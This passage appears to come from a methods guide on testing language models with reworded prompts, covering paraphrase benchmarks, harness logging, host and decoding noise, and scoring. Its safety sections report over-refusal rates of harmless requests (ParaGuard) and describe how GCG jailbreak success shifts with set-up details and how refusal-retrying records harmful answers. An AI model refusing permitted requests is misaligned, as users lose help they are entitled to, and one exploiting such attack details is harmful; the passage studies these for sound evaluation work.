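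The last column gives the precision of the automatic filter that replaced the annotators for the full test. Precision is the share of paraphrases passed by the filter that people had also accepted. For changes of voice, people had not accepted more than half of the paraphrases that the filter passed.

Chataigner and colleagues then tested nine open-weight models on BBQ and part of MMLU. Averaged over the five kinds of paraphrase, no model's accuracy changed by more than about 2.2% of its original score on either benchmark. Individual kinds had larger effects. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on BBQ fell by 0.12% overall, but it rose by 1.92% with formal style and fell by 1.6% with synonyms. The researchers conclude that averages hide effects that a tester can see only by scoring each kind separately.

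That advice is sound, but several of their most striking numbers are weak evidence for it. Falcon-7B-Instruct gained 6% on MMLU with synonyms, but its original accuracy was 24.9%, about what guessing would achieve on four-option questions. The strongest model, Gemma 3 12B, lost 7.34% on BBQ's disability questions when the voice changed and gained 3.1% on those about sexual orientation. Faulty paraphrases were most common among changes of voice, so we can't tell how much of this is due to the model's sensitivity and how much to bad writing. Changing the voice also lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU's abstract algebra questions by almost 12%, but no single kind of paraphrase had a statistically significant effect on its overall MMLU score.

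When no candidate passed the filter, they kept the original sentence. Some "paraphrases" in the test are therefore copies, which makes the measured effects smaller. A tester with a grid would do better to leave such cells empty and report how many there are.

### ParaGuard: harmless requests in five more wordings

*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* built the ParaGuard dataset to test whether over-refusal changes when a request is reworded, as the other collections do for correct answers. The paper pooled three existing sets of harmless requests that look dangerous (OR-Bench, USEBench and PHTest), removed exact duplicates and drew 2,000 requests at random as seeds.

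They generated five paraphrases of each seed by four methods: changing words, changing the register, making a keyword milder or harsher, and rewriting the sentence freely with the same intent. Each paraphrase then had to pass three automatic filters.

- Its similarity to the seed had to be at least 0.60. A small model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the filter compares the two lists.
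- Its characters could overlap with the seed's by at most 0.90, to exclude trivial edits.
- Its risk score, which combines a toxicity detector, a hate-speech detector and a general classifier, had to be between 0.30 and 0.70.

The lower limit on risk removes requests that no model would refuse. The collection that remained has about 10,700 prompts, counting seeds and paraphrases.

Nine models answered every prompt once at temperature zero, with each prompt placed inside a fixed template of safety instructions. A program marked an answer as a refusal if it contained phrases like "sorry" or "can't".

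For each refused prompt, the researchers then found the five most similar prompts that the same model had accepted. They scored each pair on how much the word embeddings differ (weight 0.4), how much the model's confidence in each next word differs (0.1), and how much less predictable one text is for the model than the other (0.5). The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts whose average score over the five pairs is at least 0.75.

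| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Confusion rate among refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 50.13% |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1% | 47.92% |
| o3 | 8.15% | 29.70% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.29% | 41.30% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.81% | 20.70% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.66% | 0.40% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.65% | 40.88% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.81% | 6.10% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.90% | 2.45% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same number of prompts, 499 and 500, but their confusion rates are 40.88% and 0.40%. The researchers' main result is that how often a model refuses harmless requests is separate from how consistently it does so.

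The over-refusal rates are easier to interpret than the confusion rates. The five accepted prompts come from the whole collection, so they need not be paraphrases of the refused one. The score also goes up as the two texts become less alike to the model, which is odd for a measure of contradiction between near-identical requests. A tester who reuses the design could more simply report the share of the 2,000 families in which the model accepted some wordings and refused others.

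The results by type of paraphrase cover only Mistral 7B and rest on few cases. The model refused 9.8% of close paraphrases that had a high risk score and few characters in common with the seed, and 4.2% of those that had a low risk score and shared more of the seed's text. The confusion rates among these refusals were 27.8% and 59.4% respectively. The researchers infer that the model is least consistent when it refuses safe-looking text, but the rates work out to only 5 of 18 refusals and 19 of 32.

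A bigger worry is that the filters were all automatic. If a harsher keyword made a request truly harmful and the filters missed it, the study counted a correct refusal as an error.

### Checking the variants

The check starts with a written definition of "same meaning", because readers who rely on intuition will disagree. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) defines paraphrases as pieces of language that carry the same meaning, possibly in different words and structures, and shows how much this depends on context. "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub" mean the same only if the club is not a sports club. "My dog is sick" can stand in for "My chihuahua is sick", but disliking chihuahuas does not mean disliking dogs.

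For capability items, the definition can rely on the answer key. Romanou and colleagues require a variant to keep the same right answer and all the information needed to find it. Harmful requests have no answer key, so a workable definition is that a full answer to the variant would give the asker the same help, in the same detail and for the same stated purpose, as one to the original would.

Next, people read the variants. If a rule produces a format, they can check the rule carefully once instead of checking every text it produces. Say five of the 11 new variants come from rules and six are paraphrases. With a hundred texts per variant, that leaves 600 to read. At two a minute, each reader needs five hours, so people should read all of them for a grid of this size.

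In larger grids, a reader has to check a random sample of the paraphrases, which can miss faults. If the reader finds none in 100 paraphrases, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 3% (with 95% confidence). At that rate, about 17 of 100 items with six paraphrases each would have at least one faulty paraphrase.

Two people should judge the same texts without consulting each other, and the tester should publish how well they agree. Raw agreement is misleading when most variants are fine. If both readers accept 90% of texts, they will agree on 82% by luck alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

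κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two such readers who agree on 90% of texts have a kappa of (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.44. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The values of 0.23 and 0.16 for synonyms in AUGMENT mean that its annotators had hardly any shared idea of a good synonym. One disputed variant said that two people had "avoided" a lot of work instead of "missed" it, which matters in a test of stereotypes because the new word blames them. Chataigner and colleagues used a third annotator to settle disagreements. In a grid it is usually better to rewrite or drop a disputed variant, since one bad wording can spoil an item.

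The readers also have to know the kind of language they are judging. None of AUGMENT's annotators had formal expertise in African American English, and two were not native speakers of English.

Automatic filters are useful for removing obvious failures first, but they can miss changes in meaning and reject valid variants. Deleting "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do", one of Wahle's examples, reverses the meaning but leaves every other word in place, so a filter based on similarity can easily let it through. AUGMENT's realism test rejected sentences that an older language model, GPT-Neo, found much more surprising than the original. This made the filter worse for African American English, perhaps because GPT-Neo is biased against the dialect. A tester who relied on it would remove some of the variation they meant to cover.

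The last step is to remove near-duplicates. If three of six paraphrases differ by one comma, the mean counts the same wording three times, and the grid looks more varied than it is. ParaGuard compared each paraphrase only with its seed, so two paraphrases of one seed could be almost identical. A program can compare every pair quickly, since six paraphrases and an original form 21 pairs per item, or 2,100 for the whole grid. Variants with typos or format changes are exempt because they are meant to be near-copies. The items themselves need the same check, especially in red-team collections, where many entries reuse one trick.

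### Softened requests and tidied questions

Language models that write paraphrases tend to go wrong in two ways that an ordinary check for similar meaning can miss.

The first is that they soften harmful requests. A cautious model asked to reword "How do I get into my neighbour's house without a key?" might produce "How do door locks work?", which keeps the topic but removes the harm. The effect on the result depends on how the tester scores answers. If a pass means a refusal, the target fails for answering an innocent question, and its refusals look fragile. If a fail requires a harmful answer, the target passes because the new question is harmless, and it looks safer than it is.

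The model may also refuse to reword a prompt, a risk Chataigner and colleagues mention for hateful text. The most extreme items then drop out of the grid or, worse, the harness stores "I'm sorry, I can't rephrase that" as a variant and sends it to the target. A simple search for refusal phrases among the variants finds these stored refusals. To prevent softening, the tester can lock the words that carry the harm (the action, its object and any amounts) and let the model change only the rest. A reader can then compare each variant with its original, without knowing which is which, and judge whether one is a request for more dangerous help. ParaGuard's milder and harsher keywords are worth testing too, but in a separate column.

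The second fault is that a model often tidies a clumsy exam question when paraphrasing it, and may leave out a distracting detail that made the question hard. This may be one reason why machine-written paraphrases lowered accuracy so little in the tests by Romanou and colleagues, who suggest that such rewriting may standardise the language, or that models may handle model-written text more easily. If so, a small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a model is robust.

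A program can check that each paraphrase keeps every number and name from the original. The tester can also exclude the paraphrasing model from the targets, as Chataigner and colleagues did. The most direct check is to have people reword a few dozen items by hand and test the target on both sets. If the target does clearly better on the machine's wordings than on the human ones, the paraphrasing has probably made the questions easier, and the two sets should have separate scores.

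## Running the grid without adding other differences

Even carefully checked wordings can produce a false result if something else changes along with them. Suppose a harness sends the plain questions on Monday and the misspelt ones on Tuesday, when the provider's servers are busy and some answers are cut short. The misspelt questions score lower, and the tester concludes that typos make the model perform worse.

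### One cell from item to score

For example, one run is the third of five repeats of the item "Is 91 a prime number?" in the variant with a typo. The harness handles this run in seven steps.

1. It reads the item from a file, along with the right answer ("no") and an identifier.
2. It puts the item into the variant's template, which gives "Is 91 a prmie number? Answer yes or no."
3. Software converts the text into the model's chat format. Developers train chat models on conversations in which special tokens mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and the markers differ between model families. A commercial provider adds them out of sight. For an open-weight model, the serving software adds them by following a chat template that comes with the model.
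4. The harness sends the request with its settings, such as the temperature, the maximum length of the answer and the amount of internal reasoning.
5. The answer comes back with a code for why it ended: the model finished, it reached the length limit, or a filter stopped it.
6. The harness writes a log record.
7. A judge scores the answer.

Only step 2 should differ between variants. To repeat the run, or to explain an odd result a month later, the tester needs a record of each answer with:

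- the item, variant and repeat number, the time, and the position in the running order;
- the full text sent, including the system prompt;
- the model's exact version, the host and, if known, the numerical precision;
- every setting, including those left at their defaults;
- the raw answer and the reason it ended;
- any errors, retries or substitutions of another model;
- the version of the harness and of the tester's own code;
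- the score and the judge that gave it.

Inspect, an open-source harness from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), stores most of this automatically. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* includes fields for the server address, package versions, the revision of the tester's code and whether that code had uncommitted changes. But by default, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. In a grid of 6,000 answers, the first few calls may cover only one or two variants, so testers would have no raw request to inspect if another template had a fault. Testers should switch on full logging, even though it makes the files larger. They can then export the run's configuration from the log with a command documented in UK AISI's *inspect log*.

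### Where each tool puts the wording

An Inspect test has a dataset, one or more solvers (steps of code that build the prompt and call the model) and a scorer. A tester can store each wording as a separate dataset entry, or make the template a setting and run the test once per template. Separate entries suit a grid better because the harness can mix all the wordings in a single run. The Inspect term for a repeat is an "epoch".

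lm-evaluation-harness, from the research group EleutherAI, keeps the prompt template in a configuration file for each benchmark, so a new wording usually means a new file. A separate setting controls whether it applies the model's chat format, and testers can easily overlook it.

Microsoft's safety-testing toolkit PyRIT has converters that rewrite a request before it is sent, for example by translating it or changing its tone. Aracan (2026), in *Red team your AI model with garak*, recommends garak, an open-source scanner from NVIDIA, for a first red-team scan. Garak sends sets of attack prompts called probes, and its detectors check the answers. Both tools are designed to find failures, so a tester who uses them for a grid has to check that every request gets every rewording, and to add the unaltered request as a column.

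Two harnesses can also run the same benchmark with different prompts. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares how four harnesses present GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Harness | Instruction added to the question | System prompt | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | Think step by step | None | 0 for API models |
| simple-evals (OpenAI) | Think step by step, then end with "Answer:" and a letter | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
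| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Give the final answer as a letter | None | 1.0 |
| openbench (Groq) | End with "Answer:" and a letter | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied by about as much when the implementation stayed the same, so the range is not good evidence of a wording effect.

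### Differences that look like wording effects

**Chat template.** A model can perform badly because its chat template puts the wrong markers around the prompt. vLLM is a popular program for serving open-weight models, and its *Chasing 100% Accuracy* advises using only copies of Kimi K2 whose chat templates include certain later fixes. Some templates also insert a standard system prompt when the tester supplies none, so a column labelled "no system prompt" may have one.

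**Answer length.** A 500-token limit may cut off many answers in a column that requires explanations and none in a column that requires a single letter. If the judge marks unfinished answers as wrong, requesting an explanation will appear to make the model worse at the task. In a safety test, the limit may cut off an answer before its harmful part, making the model look safer than it is.

**Reasoning settings.** Epoch AI found that one host, Amazon Bedrock, did not receive the correct reasoning setting for gpt-oss when requests went through the intermediary OpenRouter. The model performed the same at the low, medium and high settings. Settings also change between published results. According to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, Anthropic ran a coding benchmark with reasoning off for Claude 4 and on for Claude Opus 4.6.

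**Retries.** Most harnesses resend a request after an error. Inspect can also abandon a stalled streamed answer and try again, as UK AISI's *inspect eval-retry* describes. Retrying is harmless if the error is unrelated to the content. But if a harness treats a refusal as an error and retries up to three times, a model that refuses a request 90% of the time would end up with a harmful answer on record 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). Inspect has one option that makes a refusal fail the sample and another that retries failed samples, so testers should be wary of using them together in a safety grid.

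**Filters and substitutes.** A provider may run a separate filter that blocks a request before the model answers, or pass the request to another model. A block counts as a pass if the test targets the whole product, but if it targets the model, the cell contains no measurement. The harness has to keep the stop code to tell a filter's block from the model's own answer. UK AISI's *Model Providers* notes that combining the pieces of a streamed answer from Microsoft's Azure service would lose the filter's details, so Inspect doesn't stream those requests by default.

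Hosts often quantise a model, storing its parameters with fewer bits each to save memory and time. In one set of timings collected by *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026), a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-14B needed 9.8 GB instead of 28.1 GB and generated about twice as many tokens per second. The same review found that most reported changes in accuracy were within noise, but none of its sources gave a standard error. The review itself estimates a standard error of 3.9 points for a 164-question coding test, so a real loss of two or three points on such a test could go unnoticed.

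### One open-weight model on different hosts

Anyone may serve an open-weight model, so a tester who names only the model has not identified the service tested. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied 29 providers in late 2025, 24 of which offered at least one DeepSeek model. Providers charged similar prices for many models but differed in speed, maximum prompt length, supported request formats and how they reported errors. The study did not measure answer quality.

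Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, four times each. Every model's score varied with the host, some more than others. Some hosts returned empty or unfinished answers, and three of them cut answers off before their advertised limits. Others rejected requests when too many arrived, and Epoch AI counted these as wrong answers if they still failed after retries. Newer models fared worse than established ones. Some of the variation between hosts therefore comes from differences in reliability, which a tester can remove by repeating failed calls and reporting how many there were. Cut-off answers are harder to notice because the call appears to have succeeded.

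Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, traced many complaints about low benchmark scores to users' sampling settings. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* also reports widespread differences between the company's own API and other hosts. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it published most of its tests so that others can check. One test uses long answers to competition maths problems, since short benchmarks can hide faults in memory handling and quantisation. Moonshot AI's API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 when the model reasons, so a tester cannot run that mode at zero.

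*Think Fast* (2026) reports hosts well. It lists each model's host and numerical precision, and writes "unknown" where the host doesn't disclose the precision. Even full disclosure might not be enough. The programmer Simon Willison observes that knowing a hosted model's quantisation doesn't let him predict how it will perform, because hosts can also get details such as tool-calling conventions wrong.

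Every cell in a grid should run on the same host, with no substitutes allowed, because an intermediary like OpenRouter can otherwise send neighbouring cells to different companies.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared seven chat products from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ranges with the closest matching API models. Providers rarely reveal which model a chat product uses, so differences in scores may come from the model, the system prompt or other parts of the product. A tester who runs a grid through an API should therefore describe the target as the API model, not the chat product.

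### Why temperature zero does not give identical answers

At temperature zero, a model uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Its answers can still differ because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, the first sum is 1.004, which it rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and then 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01.

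A language model performs an enormous number of such additions for every token. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch partly determines the order of the additions. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different probabilities when the server is busy. This usually doesn't change the answer, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, the model may choose the other one, which then affects the rest of the answer.

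*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from two runs on the same question. In one, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" was ahead at 46.65%, with "know" at 46.64%, and the answers diverged from that word on.

To measure the effect on scores, they ran four small open models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations: two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They repeated this at different numerical precisions. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps two or three significant decimal digits, while FP32, a 32-bit format, keeps about seven. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, on a small maths contest (AIME'24) and a set of 500 maths problems (MATH500).

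| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The two DeepSeek models reason at length before answering, which gives near-ties more chances to occur and more text to affect. The 9.15 is less significant than it looks because AIME'24 has only 30 questions, each worth 3.3 points. On the larger set, the same model varied by about one point. Yuan and colleagues also changed the hardware, so a tester who stays on one machine will probably see less variation. Still, one point is more than the 0.4 that Claude Opus 4.5 lost to paraphrasing in the tests by Romanou and colleagues.

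Later work supports this explanation. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), a prompt can produce different outputs when decoded alone and in a batch because the order of summation changes. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that the company Thinking Machines Lab identified batching as a primary reason why most hosted models seem random to their users, and that software written to ignore batch size produces identical outputs. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), Du, Khan and colleagues got different outputs from two 16-bit formats on the same hardware. To reduce computation, their remedy recomputes only the near-ties in FP32. It raised the share of exactly matching outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of processor, but had no benefit in batches of eight or more.

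These remedies are available to people who run their own models. Customers of a commercial API can't choose the batch or the precision.

Even if repeated runs gave identical answers, the tester could still be misled. When two tokens are nearly tied, almost any edit to the prompt can change which one the model picks, including edits that have nothing to do with the typo or synonym under test. In a fully repeatable system, that change would recur on every run and look like a consistent effect of wording. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several answers at a temperature above zero if the budget allows, and using FP32 for a single greedy run.

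### Noise in safety tests

Safety tests add their own sources of variation. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) examined the usual pipeline, from choosing requests to judging responses, and found problems at every stage.

Sets of harmful requests are small, usually 100 to 500 prompts, and some studies use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the true rate could be from about 42% to 58%. The measured success rate also depends on the judge model. On more than five million answers, two common judges differed by up to 25 percentage points for the same attack.

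The software that runs the attack comes between these stages. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, the attack that searches for a string of odd characters, on 100 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then changed details that other researchers might reasonably have set differently.

| Change from the reference set-up | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| Hugging Face's default chat template instead of Meta's | 85% |
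| Standard token filter from the attack's code | 78% |
| Non-ASCII characters permitted | 73% |
| Parameters quantised to 8 bits | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

With 100 requests, each figure has a standard error of four or five points, so chance could explain several of these gaps, but it can't plausibly explain the 30-point fall without the system message. In a separate test on Llama 2, the attack reached 91% when the code accounted for an invisible space token that the model puts at the start of its answers, and 63% when it did not.

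GCG works on exact tokens, which makes it unusually sensitive to formatting. Ordinary paraphrases may be less affected, so these percentages shouldn't be used to estimate the error in a prompt grid. They do show that an unreported system message can affect results more than most of the wordings in a typical grid.

Beyer and colleagues also object to greedy decoding in safety tests, because chat products sample their answers and a model that always refuses at temperature zero may sometimes comply under normal settings. They recommend judging several sampled answers per prompt and letting each answer finish.

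Since March 2025, record-keeping has improved more than standardisation. Inspect can log every raw request, and some developers of open-weight models now test the services that host them. But in 2026, Nguyen and colleagues still found attacks being compared on unequal numbers of attempts.

### Rerunning the baseline

The easiest way to protect against all this unwanted variation is to include the original wording twice. The harness treats the copy as a 13th variant with its own label and runs it under the same conditions as the rest. In the standing grid, this adds 500 answers to the 6,000.

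Suppose the original scores 91%, an identical copy 88% and the typo variant 87%. The first two differ by three points, so the typo variant's four-point loss is weak evidence that typos matter. Without the copy, the tester would probably have reported that loss as a finding. How large a gap must be to show a real effect is a statistical question that also depends on the repeats.

The harness has to shuffle all 6,500 requests together, so that a busy hour or an unannounced update affects every column about equally. The shuffling should happen in the dataset or in code. UK AISI warns against using a model's own sampling for random assignment, because a higher temperature doesn't make equivalent orderings equally likely. Each request also needs a fixed identifier, such as "item 37, variant 4, repeat 3". After an interruption, Inspect reuses finished answers by matching identifiers. If the tester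 has shuffled the data outside Inspect, its automatic numbering can pair answers with the wrong prompts.

Caching must be off because a cache saves money by returning a stored answer when the same request comes again, so a repeat may not produce a new answer. The cache that NVIDIA documents for its evaluation software identifies a request by its content alone, so five repeats could be five copies of one answer. UK AISI avoids this in Inspect by including the repeat number in the cache's key. But the original wording and its copy have the same text, settings and repeat numbers, so even this cache could return the original's answers for the copy. The two columns would then match, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the run was free of noise.

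The copy cannot reveal problems caused by a particular wording, such as longer answers that hit the length limit or capital letters that trigger a filter. To find those, the tester should count the cut-off answers, filter stops, retries and substituted models in each column. The copy also cannot reveal a fault that affects every column, such as a wrong chat template. To find one, the tester should read one complete request per variant as the model received it, and check the baseline score against the developer's published figure, if there is one.

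## Scoring the answers

A scoring fault can affect only one column of a grid, so neither a repeated baseline nor a close look at the prompts will reveal it. If a rule accepts only a single letter, and the model tends to answer one of the 12 variants in full sentences, that column will score badly even if every answer is right.

### Five ways to score one answer

A model might answer the earlier question "Which planet is the largest? A) Saturn B) Jupiter C) Neptune" with "A gas giant, Jupiter." This reply is correct, but some scoring methods would mark it wrong.

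| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer likelihood | The harness compares how probable the model finds "A", "B" and "C" as its next token. The model writes nothing. | Possibly wrong, because "A" is also how the model would begin its sentence |
| Exact match | A program compares the whole reply with "B" | Wrong |
| Parsing rule | A program extracts the answer, here by taking the first capital letter that stands alone | Wrong, because it reads "A", which is Saturn |
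| Model judge | A second language model compares the reply with the right answer | Right |
| Human | A person does the same | Right |

Exact match and parsing rules cost almost nothing to run and always give the same result on the same text. But a rule can be too lenient. For example, a rule that passes any reply containing "Jupiter" would pass "Not Jupiter but Saturn".

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured how much the parsing rule alone can change a model's score. He had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model answer 1,319 school maths problems once, then scored the saved answers with three different rules. Taking the last number in each answer gave an accuracy of 90.37%, taking the number after a standard marker gave 87.87%, and looking for an equals sign or a set phrase gave 54.59%. The third rule can pick up a number from the middle of the working.

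A rule like that would do the most harm in the grid columns where the model shows its working. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) includes one variant that asks for only the letter and another that asks for step-by-step reasoning with the letter on the last line, so a parser has to handle both. *RoParQ* (2025) avoids much of the problem by telling the model to put its final answer after a fixed prefix. This makes the answers easier to parse, but every variant then shares an instruction that real users wouldn't write.

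### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring. They ran four open models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters and three small commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. They scored the multiple-choice benchmarks by answer likelihood and two of the others by parsing rules. Then they used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge the models' responses, giving it the question and the right answer.

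The largest change was for Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judge's scores, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation over 12 templates. It may be a slip for 1.7.)

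The ranking of the models also became more stable. Hua and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two templates rank the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The table gives the average over all pairs of templates, using the same models for both methods. The last column comes from a separate check in which people marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates.

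| Benchmark | Rank correlation, likelihood or rules | Rank correlation, model judge | Questions with the same result in all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | none | 0.81 | 88% |

(For NarrativeQA, the paper's text gives 0.40 where its table has 0.59.)

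This is good evidence that a bad scoring method can make a model look far more fragile than it is, but weaker evidence that the models are robust. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the judge scored written answers while the likelihood method used the option probabilities, so the two measured different behaviours, and part of the improvement may come from letting the model write. On GPQA-Diamond, the correlation with the judge was still only 0.50 among the four open models. The paper's headline figure of 0.90 also includes the three commercial models. On MATH, a careful rule-based scorer that recognises equivalent expressions did as well as the judge, so testers don't always need a second model.

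The last column is the most important one for a prompt grid. Hua and colleagues read it as showing that templates have minimal impact. But human markers found that 27% of the questions across all six benchmarks had a right answer under some templates and a wrong one under others. Each of these questions fails a worst-case test. The average score hardly moves because the gains and losses cancel out. Some of the changes may be due to chance, since each question got only one answer per template.

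*The Wording Effect* (2026) counts changes in each direction separately so they don't cancel out. It calls a change from wrong to right "positive drift" and a change from right to wrong "negative drift". A grid can include the same two numbers for each variant, measured against the original wording.

### When the format is part of the task

A model judge accepts answers in the wrong format, which is a mistake if a program will use them. *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse* (Liu and Meng, 2026) tested five small models from 2025 on 150 queries, each with five reworded versions. When the original task asked for a bare label or a single choice, rewording often led the models to reply in conversational prose, even at temperature zero. Only about 22% of the replies to reworded prompts contained the correct label.

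The test behind that figure was not especially strict. The program accepted the label as a whole word anywhere in the reply, so a model could surround it with prose and still pass. Liu and Meng say the remaining 78% fell outside the set of allowed answers. But the two shares add up to 100%, which leaves no room for replies with a valid but wrong label, so the 78% may include some of those. It may also include correct replies in other words, such as "favourable" for "positive", which a judge would accept.

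The tester also has to make sure that each variant still asks for the format. In *Composition Collapse* (2026), a Qwen model used the required tags in 100% of its answers when the prompt requested them and in none when it didn't. Scoring the second group on its tags would measure the prompt, not the model. The same experiment found that leaving out the instruction to reason first changed the final answer on most of the 122 questions, so the marking can't account for all of the sensitivity there. (Many testers would say that removing such an instruction changes the task.)

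Maiti and Chowdhury (2026), in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, separated the two kinds of failure more cleanly. They asked eight open models to sort 4,000 news items into four categories and answer in JSON, a text format that programs can read. Each answer needed a category, a quotation from the item and a list of three key phrases. They ran the original prompt and three paraphrases, which kept all the format rules, three times each.

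These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Prompt | Contains readable JSON | Meets every format rule | Same category as with the original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.6% | 50.3% | |
| Paraphrase 1 | 31.2% | 0.7% | 94.1% |
| Paraphrase 2 | 97.9% | 58.0% | 95.4% |
| Paraphrase 3 | 30.9% | 8.1% | 95.3% |

For one sports story, the model chose the right category with both the original prompt and paraphrase 1. With the paraphrase, however, it left out the square brackets around the three key phrases. This made the JSON invalid, so a program would get no answer from it, although a person could still see that the category was correct.

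Chance doesn't explain the collapse. When Maiti and Chowdhury ran the original prompt three times, 98.4% of the items either produced readable JSON every time or failed to every time. Their 150-token limit may have cut some answers off before the JSON was complete, but software would still fail to read those answers.

The right score depends on who or what will use the answer. The Qwen model is fairly robust to these paraphrases if a person reads the answer, but two of the three break the system about 70% of the time if a program reads it. Some programs can recover from these failures. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), 75.7% of first attempts by nine models passed the format check, and 85.8% would have passed if the check had allowed pure formatting faults. With a loop that asked the model to repair failed answers, 948 of 973 runs finished. A tester whose product has such a loop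 should score the result after repair and count the extra calls.

A capability grid should therefore store content and format as separate results. *TREAT* (2026), which asks for the names of mathematical theorems in several equivalent representations, distinguishes wrong answers, abstentions and malformed output. Qwen3 Coder 480B produced malformed output 25.21% of the time and scored lower overall than the much smaller Gemma 3 12B. But when it did name a theorem, the name was exactly right 93.8% of the time.

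The share of malformed answers also helps to explain a fall in accuracy. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) studied models that got worse as the prompt included more worked examples. One lost half its accuracy while all its labels remained valid, so the loss came from wrong labels. For two others, the malformed share rose to between 90% and 98%, which caused part of their loss.

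Even when a judge scores the content, a simple program should check anything that has to run, because a judge that reads code for its general approach could easily overlook a missing bracket. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), a study of judge-based evaluation, one trained model's code failed a syntax check in more than half of its answers on 283 of 421 prompts. The base model's code did so on none.

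### Eight evaluators on the same harmful answers

Safety tests have no answer key, so scoring them requires a definition of harm. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition. Another 23 gave none, and most of the rest took theirs from earlier work or left the definition to an evaluator model.

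To see how much this matters, they collected answers to 520 harmful requests from Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct under the GCG attack. They then applied eight evaluators to the same 1,040 answers. One evaluator searches for refusal phrases and counts any answer without one as a success for the attacker. Three are ready-made safety classifiers, and four are prompts that ask GPT-4o to judge the answers. One of the researchers also labelled every answer by hand and found 48 successes.

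| Evaluator | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 | Successes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | | |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
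| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

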